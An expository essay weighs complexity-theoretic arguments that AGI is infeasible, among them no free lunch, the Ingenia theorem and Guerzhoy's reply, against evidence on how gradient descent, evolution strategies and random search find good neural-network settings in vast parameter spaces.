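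A year later the computer scientist Michael Rabin gave this worry a mathematical form. He and Michael Fischer had studied statements about whole numbers that involve addition but not multiplication. A computer can always work out whether such a statement is true, but Fischer and Rabin proved that any method for doing so takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statement of every sufficiently large length n, where c is a fixed positive number. This bound is squared each time cn rises by one. When cn is 8, the bound is 2^256, which is more than the 2^250 configurations that Smith's atoms could try in a billion years.

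Rabin suggested that programs for proving theorems would "very often, perhaps even almost always" fail on rather short statements. He and Fischer had proved only that at least one statement of each length is this hard. This is a *worst-case* result, so typical statements, or the ones people care about, might be much easier. Most of the later theorems have the same limitation.

### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the *no free lunch theorem*, which states that any two search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems, provided that neither tests the same candidate twice. On this average, hill climbing is no better than blind search, or even than a method designed to go downhill.

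For example, suppose a landscape consists of four positions in a row, each with a height from 1 to 10, giving 10,000 possible landscapes. A searcher has found a height of 4 at the second position and 7 at the third. A hill climber would try the fourth position next, because the ground seems to rise in that direction. But of the 100 landscapes that match these two heights, 30 have a fourth position higher than 7, and 30 have a first position higher than 7. The hill climber therefore has no advantage over a searcher who tries the first position.

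If we keep only the landscapes in which neighbouring heights differ by at most 3, the fourth position can have any height from 4 to 10, and the first any height from 1 to 7. The fourth is higher than 7 in three cases out of seven, and the first never is. Hill climbing works here because the heights already seen carry information about the rest.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies the theorem to learning. Averaged over every possible rule connecting inputs to outputs, all learning algorithms make the same number of errors. An algorithm can do well on some tasks only because of its *inductive bias*, the conclusions it favors before seeing any data, and the same bias makes it do badly on others. The paper concludes that nobody can speak of "general learning" without assuming something about the tasks. This is correct, but it isn't much of an obstacle for engineers. People can't learn arbitrary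 rules either, and nobody thinks this proves they lack general intelligence.

### The search for a search

One could reply to Wolpert and Macready that a searcher only needs a method that suits the problem at hand. William Dembski and Robert Marks, who advocate intelligent design (the view that living things show signs of a designer), argued in *The Search for a Search* (2010) that someone has to find such a method among all the possible ones. They argued that this search for a method is no easier than the original search, and they call this *conservation of information*.

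In a simple version of the argument, let p be the chance that a blind search succeeds, and suppose that the average chance of success over all search methods is also p. Then at most a fraction p/q of the methods can have a chance of q or better, because a larger fraction would by itself raise the average above p.

On the panel of ten switches, one blind try has a 1 in 1,024 chance of opening the door, and at most 1 in 512 methods can open it half the time. Someone who picks a method at random and uses it once therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of both picking one of these good methods and opening the door with it, which is no better than one blind try. Dembski and Marks measure the advantage of a good method in bits, as log₂(q/p), which is 9 bits here.

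The arithmetic is correct, and it is a fair objection to taking a good search method for granted. Baum's account of evolution's building blocks raises the same question. But the calculation assumes that the average method is no better than blind search, which is true if every method is as likely as every other. Engineers, however, choose methods based on what they know about the problem, and the world has regularities that make some methods better than others.

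In *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2007), the mathematician Olle Häggström worked out what the corresponding assumption about landscapes would mean for biology. If all fitness landscapes were equally likely, a genome with one changed letter would be no more likely to work than a random one. At one copying error per 100 million letters, a child is born with about 60 new mutations, so under this assumption hardly any child would survive. This is the extreme case in Peck and Waxman's comparison, and real landscapes are nothing like it.

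Micah Goldblum and colleagues made a similar case for machine learning in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023). There are too few short descriptions for most possible datasets to have one. If 1,000 yes-or-no labels are random, the chance that they have a description shorter than 900 bits is less than 1 in 2^100. Yet Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in real datasets a great deal. Real data are therefore very unlike the random data that dominate the average in the no free lunch theorem.

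The theorem also fails if simple problems count for more than complicated ones. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, points to proofs of this by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt. They halve a problem's weight for each additional bit in its description, much as Levin's universal search divides up its time. Some methods then do better than others on average.

But a pattern can be simple and still be impossible to find in practice. Everything a modern cipher produces has a short description, namely a short program and a secret key of perhaps 128 bits. To someone without the key, the output looks like random noise, and nobody knows a practical way for them to predict the next bit better than by guessing. So although the regularity of the world answers the no free lunch theorem, it doesn't guarantee that a learner can discover the regularities.

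### Whether finding a compact program is NP-hard

This is the difficulty Baum had in mind when he called the search for a mind's compact program *NP-hard*.

A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. Those problems include breaking most of the codes now in use and thousands of scheduling and design problems for which nobody has found such a method. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time. Nobody has proved this conjecture, which is written P ≠ NP.

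Baum's claim is true of some versions of the problem. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a neural network with only two hidden units and one output unit. According to *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026), they proved that it is NP-complete (both in NP and NP-hard) to decide whether any settings of this network would classify a given list of examples correctly. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that finding a short program that fits a set of examples is also NP-hard.

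Another natural version of the problem is to find the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes it as a central open question whether a fast way to estimate this length would lead to fast methods for NP-complete problems.

Even where Baum is right, NP-hardness only concerns the worst case. Blum and Rivest's theorem implies that good settings for a network may exist without any reason to expect a training method to find them. But as *The Mathematics of AI Winters* notes, it doesn't imply that the networks people actually train are hard to train.

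In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, which differ in how worst-case and typical difficulty are related. In Heuristica, NP contains hard problems, but every problem in NP has a fast method that gives the right answer for almost all inputs. In Pessiland, some problems are hard for typical inputs too, but they can't be used to make secure codes. Nobody knows which world is ours, but the two kinds of difficulty are connected. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* reports that if every problem in NP were easy on average, one problem about description length would be easy even in the worst case.

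An engineer can also settle for a program that isn't the shortest. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of towns is NP-hard, yet Keld Helsgaun, a Danish computer scientist, found a tour of 1.9 million places that is provably within 0.05% of the shortest length. But some NP-hard problems don't allow such good approximations, and the most ambitious of the impossibility theorems applies even to very poor approximations.

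### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, announced a proof that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They named their theorem after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to build such a system from examples of human behaviour. Ingenia can use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia can draw as many as time allows.

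The formal version of the task, which van Rooij and colleagues call *AI-by-Learning*, describes each situation as a string of n bits and each behaviour as a string of some fixed length. For every situation s there is a set B_s of behaviours that a person might display in it. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given number of bits K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program behaves in a human-like way in a randomly drawn situation. On the right, |B_s|/|B| is the fraction of all behaviours that would be human-like in that situation, which is how often guessing would succeed. The program has to beat guessing by the margin ε(n), which can be tiny but must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If there are two possible behaviours, only one of them human-like, and each situation takes n = 1,000 bits to describe, a margin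 of 1/n means being right 50.1% of the time. Ingenia only has to find such a program with a similarly small probability.

According to Gyges, van Rooij and colleagues estimate that a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. That is about 900 bits, or one yes-or-no choice per second. Nobody could list the right behaviour for each situation. The proof does not use this estimate, which only illustrates how large the numbers get.

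The proof is a *reduction*, which shows that a problem is hard by showing that a fast method for it would also solve another problem already known to be hard. The other problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a list of examples, each pairing a string with a single bit. The examples are guaranteed to fit one of two cases, and the task is to decide which. Either some fast program of at most k bits predicts the bit perfectly, or no program of that size predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss.

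The example of the cipher suggests why it is hard to tell the two cases apart, even though they are so different. The bits might come from a short program that nobody can find, and would then look just like coin tosses. Hirahara's result implies that no polynomial method can reliably distinguish the two cases, assuming a widely believed conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We could treat the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance as situations and the bits as behaviours, and give the examples to the method with K set to k. We could run the method enough times, testing each program it returns on fresh examples. If a perfect program exists, the method must sometimes find a program that beats guessing. If none exists, no program it finds can do noticeably better than guessing. We could therefore tell from the best score which case is true, which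 would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, Ingenia's method can't exist.

This kind of result is much stronger than the no free lunch theorem. It applies to every fast method, including hill climbing, and it holds even when a short and fast program for the task is guaranteed to exist, so pointing out that the world is orderly is not enough to dismiss it.

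Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any system engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and they call such systems "decoys". They think the same is true of systems for a single open-ended ability, such as language or reasoning. They also argue that building the abilities separately wouldn't help, because a fast way to combine them would contradict the theorem. They accept that current systems can seem impressively human, but argue that anyone who finds a system very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

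### Whether human behaviour is one of the hard cases

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap between the theorem and these conclusions. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the examples as situations paired with human behaviour. But the reduction runs Ingenia's method on examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not relate to human behaviour. A method that learns well from human behaviour might fail on those examples, in which case the reduction would not work.

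The appendix to their paper avoids this by requiring the method to work "regardless of the distribution", that is, whatever process generates the examples. The proof can then succeed, but it establishes only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, fast program could produce. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists had long known that some such patterns can't be learned. The theorem doesn't show that human behaviour is one of them.

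Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The mathematics does not change, so the same proof would show that no machine can learn to label these photographs, even though neural networks have done so since 2012. It would also rule out learning the trivial task of sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

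His other comparison is with SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a set of switches can satisfy a list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 8 is off, or switch 20 is on". Some lists are extremely hard, but the problem is easy if every condition mentions only two switches. Whenever one half of a condition fails, the other half must hold, so each choice forces a chain of others, and a computer can follow the chain to see whether it leads to a contradiction. Showing that a particular list is hard therefore requires an argument about that list, not just the fact that SAT is NP-complete.

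Van Rooij and colleagues have a partial answer. The distribution in their proof is restricted to those that a computer can sample from in polynomial time, and they assume human behaviour meets this condition. Guerzhoy replies that the condition still allows a great many distributions that no group of people would produce. One example is a distribution in which every behaviour is the output of a cryptographic hash function, a procedure for scrambling data that nobody knows how to reverse.

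A defender of the theorem could say that people sometimes produce such outputs, because a person with pen and paper can follow any algorithm. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the examples include the written steps, and that the task is unnatural if they don't. No one would expect a human-like machine to guess a message that someone had encrypted with a secret key. AI-by-Learning only requires the program to beat guessing on average, so a few impossible situations wouldn't prevent it from succeeding.

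Guerzhoy thinks a proof that machines can't learn human behaviour would need a precise mathematical description of that behaviour, which nobody has. The proof would also have to account for learning algorithms whose inductive bias happens to suit human behaviour, as the design of some networks suits natural images. He doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour.

The low standard that van Rooij and colleagues set also makes their conclusion easy to test. To make the theorem stronger, they counted even a program slightly better than guessing as a success. They then say that existing systems fail to meet this standard. But a chatbot's reply is usually something a person would say, while a random string of letters almost never is. Gyges points out that even the autocorrect on a phone does better than chance. Careful tests may show many differences between a chatbot and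 a person, but those differences don't show that the chatbot does no better than a random string. So the observations contradict the conclusion, even though the theorem itself may be correct.

Another possible defence is that the difficulty begins only in situations more complex than those in which people have tried these systems. The theorem neither excludes nor supports this, because it concerns how the computation required grows as n increases and gives no figure for any particular n. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes this complaint about complexity theory in general, saying that its results mostly describe the limiting behaviour of fully general, deterministic methods and give no practical information about what AI can do. The word "deterministic" is wrong in this case, since the Ingenia theorem also covers methods that use chance, but the rest of the complaint applies.

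Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts the arguments against language models by the kind of limit they involve. Many that sound like claims about what a machine can compute or represent turn out to be claims that a model can't learn human language from a feasible amount of data. One of these is the argument of van Rooij and colleagues, which came with a proof, but Guerzhoy repeats that the proof supports a different claim from the one they announced.

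That paper also presents a dilemma for people who believe that producing creatures with human-level language is intractable. A physical process on Earth produced such creatures, so either P = NP and the problem wasn't intractable, or something exponentially unlikely happened. Guerzhoy finds it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such luck. I find this less convincing than his first reply. Shulman and Bostrom's discussion of selection effects shows that luck is hard to rule out. The dilemma also doesn't directly affect the Ingenia theorem, which is about learning to imitate behaviour from examples, whereas evolution had no human behaviour to imitate.

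### The comparison with creationist arguments

Gyges thinks all such arguments repeat the mistake in the creationist argument about proteins, which counts the possible arrangements and ignores the small steps that lead to the ones that work. Gyges compares this to arguing that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. Things that work also tend to resemble one another. The proteins people use to see red and green are about 96% alike, so it's fairly easy to get one from the other, although either would be very hard to produce from nothing.

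The comparison fits the no free lunch theorem when people use that theorem to argue that search can't work. It fits Dembski and Marks even better, since they were attacking the same theory of evolution. But it doesn't fit the Ingenia theorem. Gyges treats the count of 10^270 situations as the core of that argument and answers that human behaviours resemble one another, so a machine need not consider every situation. But the proof doesn't depend on the machine doing so. In the hard cases, a single short program accounts for all the examples, and fast methods still can't find it. Guerzhoy's objection is the one that works, because he asks whether human behaviour is among those cases.

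Baum doesn't make the creationist mistake either. His argument depends on evolution having succeeded, and he doubted that engineers had the resources to do the same. Showing that evolution works, or that landscapes have slopes, doesn't address that doubt. The comparison with creationism is fairer for the simplest form of the argument, in which someone cites only the number of possible programs.

Gyges mainly criticizes a different argument that starts from the same large numbers. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky considered all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, and observed that any claim about all of them has 2^1,000,000,000,000 chances to be false. Gyges accepts this as a reason to think that minds with very strange goals are possible, but objects to using it to predict what AI systems will be like, since engineers don't pick minds at random. The size of the design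 space is a poor guide both to which mind they will build and to how long they will take.

### A test in mathematics

In mathematics, a worst-case argument can be compared with what has actually happened. Dean and Naibo, who are philosophers of mathematics, argued in 2024 that finding proofs is inherently difficult for any computer, for much the same reasons that Rabin had given fifty years earlier. They treated the task as deciding, for every possible statement, whether it follows from the standard axioms. Work by Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s implies that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. For simpler kinds of mathematics, an algorithm may exist but be far too slow, as Fischer and Rabin had shown for statements about addition.

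From this Dean and Naibo concluded that AI "will not lead to a substantial reduction in the difficulty" of finding proofs. They also argued that the parallel processing in modern AI doesn't help. A chip can only do a fixed number of operations at once, so it can't change how quickly the work grows as problems get larger.

Dean and Naibo saw the main weakness in their own argument: mathematicians don't work on arbitrary statements, and a special class of cases may be much easier than the general problem. For instance, there has long been a quick test for whether a number of the form 2^m − 1 is prime, but it doesn't work for other numbers. The questions that interest mathematicians may also form an easier class. They thought this possibility was important, and wrote that it would be highly relevant if computers had already settled a long-standing open question, or seemed about to.

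At the time, Dean and Naibo knew of no famous question that a computer had settled. They examined three less famous successes. In the 1990s a program proved that a short list of axioms, proposed by Herbert Robbins, is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 2016 a SAT-solving program settled a question about dividing whole numbers into two groups. In the third case, researchers used a language model to improve a bound in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. Dean and Naibo considered all three to be refined forms of brute force. Each question was whether some finite object exists, and a computer can show that one does by generating candidates until it finds one that works.

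Two years later, in December 2026, a writer using the name djbinder published *Quantifying the mathocalypse* on the online forum LessWrong, ranking open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

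The new results are also hard to explain as brute force. Generating and testing candidates is most useful for finding counterexamples, and djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding them. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people obtained over the previous decade.

The theorems that Dean and Naibo relied on still hold, and no algorithm can decide every mathematical statement. But Dean and Naibo mistakenly assumed that the difficulty of the whole class accurately measures the difficulty of the questions mathematicians ask. People tend to ask questions that they can understand and that relate to what they already know, and djbinder's count suggests that many of these are far easier than the worst case.

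Some of the problems that remain open may be as hard as the pessimists feared, and there is no general way to tell in advance. Mathematics also suits search unusually well, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly and with near certainty. As Byrnes pointed out, nobody can test a new learning algorithm so easily.

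## How training finds good settings in an even larger space

Engineers who train neural networks routinely search a design space far larger than the one Baum considered hopeless. A neural network is in effect a very long formula whose adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, determine what it computes. Suppose a network has 10^11 parameters of 16 bits each. A complete setting then takes 1.6 × 10^12 bits, so there are 2^(1.6 × 10^12) possible settings. That exponent is 20,000 times the 80 million in Baum's estimate. The number of possible settings has about 480 billion digits, which would fill 160 million pages, compared with 8,000 pages for Baum's number.

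Training such a network still takes on the order of a million steps or fewer. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion fragments of words. It processed 3.2 million fragments per step, so the search took about 94,000 steps and tried only about that many settings, though each step required a great deal of arithmetic.

### Gradient descent

Training usually starts from random parameters and needs a measure of error. For a language model, the error is high when the network gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. *Gradient descent* works out how the error would change if each parameter rose slightly, and then moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the error:

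new setting = old setting − η × gradient

The gradient is the list of these rates of change, one for each parameter, and η is a small number that controls the length of the step.

For example, a model with two parameters predicts y as w × x + b, starting with w = 1 and b = 0. When x is 2, it predicts 2, but the correct answer is 5. The error, measured as the square of the difference, is 9. Its rate of change is −12 with respect to w and −6 with respect to b, so raising either parameter would reduce the error, and raising w would reduce it twice as fast. With η = 0.05, the step changes w to 1.6 and b to 0.3. The prediction becomes 3.5, and the error falls to 2.25.

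*Backpropagation* finds the gradient of a large network with about as much computation as running the network three times. The network computes its answer in layers, and the computer stores the intermediate results. It then works backwards from the error. It first calculates how much each number in the last layer affected the error, then uses those results to do the same for the layer before, and continues to the first layer. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as running the network once. Without backpropagation, the computer could change one parameter at a time and rerun the network to see how the error changes, but with 10^11 parameters, a single step would take 10^11 runs.

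Gradient descent solves the problem of credit assignment much more efficiently than the hill climbing that Baum described, in which each trial tests one change. Natural selection gets even less information, because a creature's whole life produces a single result, its number of surviving offspring. Each step of gradient descent produces a separate result for every parameter, as if all the switches on the panel showed at once which way to move. This information is reliable only close to the current setting, so training takes many small steps.

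The method also needs small changes to have small effects, as they usually do in a network but not in an ordinary program. In exchange, engineers accept a larger system that is harder to understand. According to *Loss landscapes and understanding deep learning* (2023), neural networks sacrifice some modularity and interpretability to turn an exponential problem into a polynomial one. Baum wanted a compact program, which can be very hard to find. A much longer program can be easier to find, even though there are far more possible programs of that length.

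### Why training rarely gets stuck

*Loss landscapes and understanding deep learning* reports that large networks appear to have almost no *local minima*, poor settings where gradient descent could stop because every small change increases the error. Nearly all the places where the slope is zero are *saddle points*, from which the error rises in some directions and falls in others, like the middle of a mountain pass. As with genomes, the huge number of directions helps, because the error is unlikely to rise in all of them.

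For training to succeed, the slope must also be related to the pattern the network should learn. Tomaso Poggio, a neuroscientist who studies the theory of learning, proposes two reasons why it usually is. In the draft book *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning* (Poggio, 2026), he argues that any function a computer can evaluate efficiently is *compositionally sparse*, meaning that it consists of simple functions that each depend on only a few inputs. A deep network can represent these one layer at a time. The second reason is *genericity*, the principle that a learnable pattern should not depend on an arbitrary choice of where to put zero on each scale. He argues that this gives training a useful gradient.

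The odd-or-even rule that Valiant's model of evolution could not learn illustrates both ideas. With three signals, the task is to decide whether an odd number are on. If each is on half the time, knowing one of them doesn't help. But if each is on three-quarters of the time, the answer is "odd" in 62.5% of cases when the first signal is on and 37.5% when it is off, so a learner can make progress with one signal at a time. With fifty signals, this difference shrinks to less than two parts in a million billion, so the slope is useful only when the rule depends on a few inputs.

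Poggio describes both principles as logical inevitabilities, but a later chapter of the same draft calls genericity a conjecture. The argument relies heavily on genericity, because compositional sparsity alone doesn't make a pattern learnable. Ciphers, for example, are compositionally sparse because they are efficient to compute.

### How common good settings are

A network can fit its training examples perfectly and still fail on new ones, so it also matters what proportion of the settings that fit are good. Many settings compute exactly the same function. Rearranging the 1,000 neurons in a layer, along with their connections, gives about 4 × 10^2,567 settings that behave identically, but this multiplies good and bad settings alike. Good ones gain an advantage because a simple function needs only part of a large network, which leaves the other parameters free to vary.

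Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a version of this. They considered a learner that picks at random from all the settings of a large network that fit the training examples, with no preference for simple ones. If a small network can also explain the data, it corresponds to an enormous volume of settings of the large one. They showed that the learner's error rate on new examples is then at most about

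w × d × W × D / n

Here w and d are the width and depth of the small network, W and D are those of the large one, and n is the number of examples. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Suppose the large network is 1,000 neurons wide and ten layers deep, and a network ten neurons wide and two layers deep would be enough. The formula then gives 200,000 examples, before the omitted factors, although the large network has about 10 million parameters. A version of the result holds even when some of the training labels are wrong.

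Madhow and Wang cite the machine-learning researcher Andrew Wilson and others for the common view that modern training succeeds because it leads to simple solutions. Madhow and Wang's theorem suggests that part of the preference for simple solutions comes from the network itself, whatever method is used to find the setting.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measured the preference for simple functions directly in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* Their networks gave a yes or no for each of the 128 combinations of seven binary inputs, which allows 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, different functions. They set the parameters at random 100 million times and recorded the resulting functions. The probability of getting a given function fell roughly exponentially with its description length, which they estimated with a compression method. The number of functions grows exponentially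 with description length, so the two effects nearly cancelled, and random networks produced simple and complex functions about equally often. Picking a function at random would nearly always give a complex one.

They then trained networks on 64 of the combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions match the training half, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than guessing on the test half. The trained networks did much better when the correct function was simple. To check that the preference for simplicity was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by starting from larger random parameters. These networks did much worse on simple functions, even though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average one. When the correct function was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. The preference for simplicity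 helps because the patterns people want networks to learn are usually far simpler than random ones.

### Finding networks by guessing

If most settings that fit the data are good, then guessing should also produce good networks. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, using a network of more than 10,000 parameters. They gave it between 2 and 32 training images of two kinds, and drew all its parameters at random until it classified every image correctly. The network could fit the training images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the guessed networks did about as well on the test images as networks trained by gradient descent, when both had similar errors on the training images. Without that condition, gradient descent would have done much better.

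*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the result to the design of the network. Guessing still worked with another measure of error, but it failed with a network designed without a bias toward simple functions. Some bad settings also fit the training images, but random guesses seldom find them.

Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein disputed the original comparison. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that the pair found that guessed networks did worse than trained ones, and attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had chosen the starting parameters and adjusted the errors. Another team used larger training sets and found that typical settings often did as well as trained ones.

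Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They couldn't test this by guessing settings, because the number of guesses needed rises too fast as images are added. Guesses that labelled the images at random would match 32 two-way labels about once in 4 billion tries, and each extra image would double that number. Instead, they used networks whose parameters could take only two values, and estimated how many settings had each combination of training and test accuracy. Their method changes a few parameters at a time and favours combinations it has visited less often. The longest run took nearly four weeks.

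Their simplest network had 75,958 parameters, so it had 2^75,958 possible settings. The table gives its accuracy on new handwritten digits, where random guessing would get 10%.

| Training examples | Typical setting that fits them | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The gap generally shrank as the data increased, although in a deeper network it widened again between 300 and 600 digits. So Chiang and colleagues seem to have been wrong that gradient descent adds little when data are scarce. But they were right that good settings can be common among those that fit the data, since with 600 examples a typical setting that fits recognises three-quarters of new digits.

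Blind search is still impractical, because very few settings fit a large training set. Gradient descent makes it possible to reach the ones that do.

### Random changes to a trained network

Random search does work in spaces of billions of parameters if it starts from a network that has already learned a great deal. *Evolution strategies* make randomly altered copies of a network, score each copy on a task, and combine the alterations according to the scores:

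change in setting = (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

Each ε is a random change to all the parameters at once. Z is the number of standard deviations by which the copy with that change scored above or below the average, N is the number of copies, and α controls the length of the step. Changes that scored below average count negatively, so the network moves away from them.

Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with at most a few million parameters, so most people assumed that the method could not handle large language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues used 30 copies to adjust every parameter of models with up to 8 billion parameters. One test was Countdown, a puzzle in which a player uses arithmetic to make a target from given numbers. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. A model with 7 billion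 parameters improved from 31.2% to 66.8%. Two standard forms of reinforcement learning, which reward successful answers and use gradients, reached at most 55.1% with the same number of practice problems.

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) found that for long stretches of training, all 30 copies did worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. So the method often does not improve by following a few copies that happen to be better.

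Suppose every alteration of a certain length lowers the network's score by about five points because it disturbs things the network already does well. The alteration's direction also adds or subtracts up to one point. All the copies will then score between four and six points below the original, but those that lost four moved in a better direction than those that lost six. A step a tenth as long in the better direction gains 0.1 points. The damage grows with the square of the length, so it falls to 0.05 points, and the network improves. In the runs that Dailey and colleagues studied most closely, their formulas imply that the combined step was about an eleventh as long as the alterations.

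Combining the copies helps too, because the useful parts of the alterations add up while the random parts largely cancel. Moving a short distance towards only the best copy also improved the network, but less. Smaller alterations produced some copies that were better than the original, but training with them was slower.

Still, 30 copies provide very little information about billions of directions. In a simple version of the model, only about one part in 15,000 of each step's length would point directly up the slope for a network with 7 billion parameters. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues from the same geometry that direct evolution strategies are "ineffective and unstable" for language models unless the search is restricted to fewer dimensions, because random directions are nearly all at right angles to the useful one. The geometry is correct, and a restricted search may well work better, but the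 experiments show that the direct method can succeed. It can do so if most directions have little effect on the task, because moving in them then does little harm.

The number of copies needed also depends on how the experimenter scores them. If answers are marked only right or wrong, two copies may get the same score, and comparing them then provides no information. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, conclude that some failures of very small populations come from the scoring and from how the method adjusts the scores. A finer measure of error has worked with a population of one. Cho and Han don't claim that two copies are always enough.

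### Why the starting point matters

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, used an even cruder method on *pretrained* models, which have already learned to predict large amounts of text, most of it written by people. They made up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a model, kept the best 50, and combined their answers by vote. Although no alteration built on an earlier one, the results were competitive with reinforcement learning and evolution strategies for the same amount of training computation.

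The density of helpful alterations rose with the size of the model. The method didn't improve a model with 100 million parameters, but it began to work well at about 1.5 billion. It achieved almost nothing on networks without pretraining, whatever their size. Most of the successful alterations made the model better at one task and worse at others.

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that continues curves. With no pretraining, none of 1,000 small alterations made it continue a straight line correctly. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, the alterations produced many different continuations, including some close to the right one. Pretraining seems to create useful parts that small changes can recombine, much as control genes do in Baum's account of evolution.

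The gains were partly superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, the altered models gained 19 percentage points by putting answers the original model could already produce into the required format, and 12.3 points by solving problems it got wrong. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning also came from formatting. *Iterative RandOpt* describes a later version that trains a single model to imitate the voters and then repeats the process. This version reached 92.9% on the same kind of problem with a 7-billion-parameter model, ahead of the standard methods using the same amount of computation.

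Evolution strategies can train a language model from scratch, but this takes far more trials than adjusting a model that has already learned. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small model this way with populations from 2 to 1,048,576, and found that large populations were necessary. With the largest, the model needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text, compared with 8 for random guessing and 3.58 for a different kind of network they trained by gradient descent.

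The density of good designs thus varies across the space. It can be negligible near a random starting point and high near a trained one, so a search that begins with gradient descent can later succeed by guessing.

### Go as an earlier test

The number of possibilities is a poor guide to how hard a problem is, as the board game Go had already shown. A Go board has 361 points, each of which can be empty, black or white. That gives about 10^172 arrangements, of which about 10^170 are legal. A complete strategy chooses a move in every legal position, so even with only two options in each, there would be 2^(10^170) strategies.

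In October 2009, Hsu reported that Baum had moved to Berkeley to found a company based on his own ideas, and that its first project was to develop a world-class Go program. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It used neural networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions, and looked ahead only along the sequences of moves they favoured. The networks had first learned from games between people.

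A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Even if we count the 1,600 simulated continuations before each move, this comes to only about 10^12 positions. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi and Go.

These programs had advantages that someone building a general intelligence would lack. The rules of Go are short and exact, a computer can play millions of games quickly, and the winner is always clear.

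### Where the knowledge comes from

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a 2023 post by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has done AI research at Amazon and Google Brain, accepts that training works but denies that it can be a shortcut. According to the post, what a system can infer from new data depends on what it already knows. Neither a person nor a machine can learn to calculate powers before learning to multiply, so a system that starts with no knowledge will need a lot of data and time.

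A system could learn from very little data if it started with inductive biases that suited the world well enough, but the author argues that such biases are themselves a form of knowledge. In the extreme case, a random network might happen to have exactly the parameters of a fully trained one, and so have all the knowledge without having learned any of it. The author guesses that the space of possible configurations is 100 billion orders of magnitude too large for such luck, and for the network of 10^11 parameters that guess is, if anything, too low.

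The right biases must therefore come from design or from learning. People have not been good at designing them. Computer vision researchers spent years programming features by hand, such as counts of the edges running in each direction, and then networks that learned their own features did better. Evolution adjusted the biases of animals over many generations. Engineers don't have that much time, so the author thinks they have to train general learners on terabytes of text, and expects this always to be slow and wasteful.

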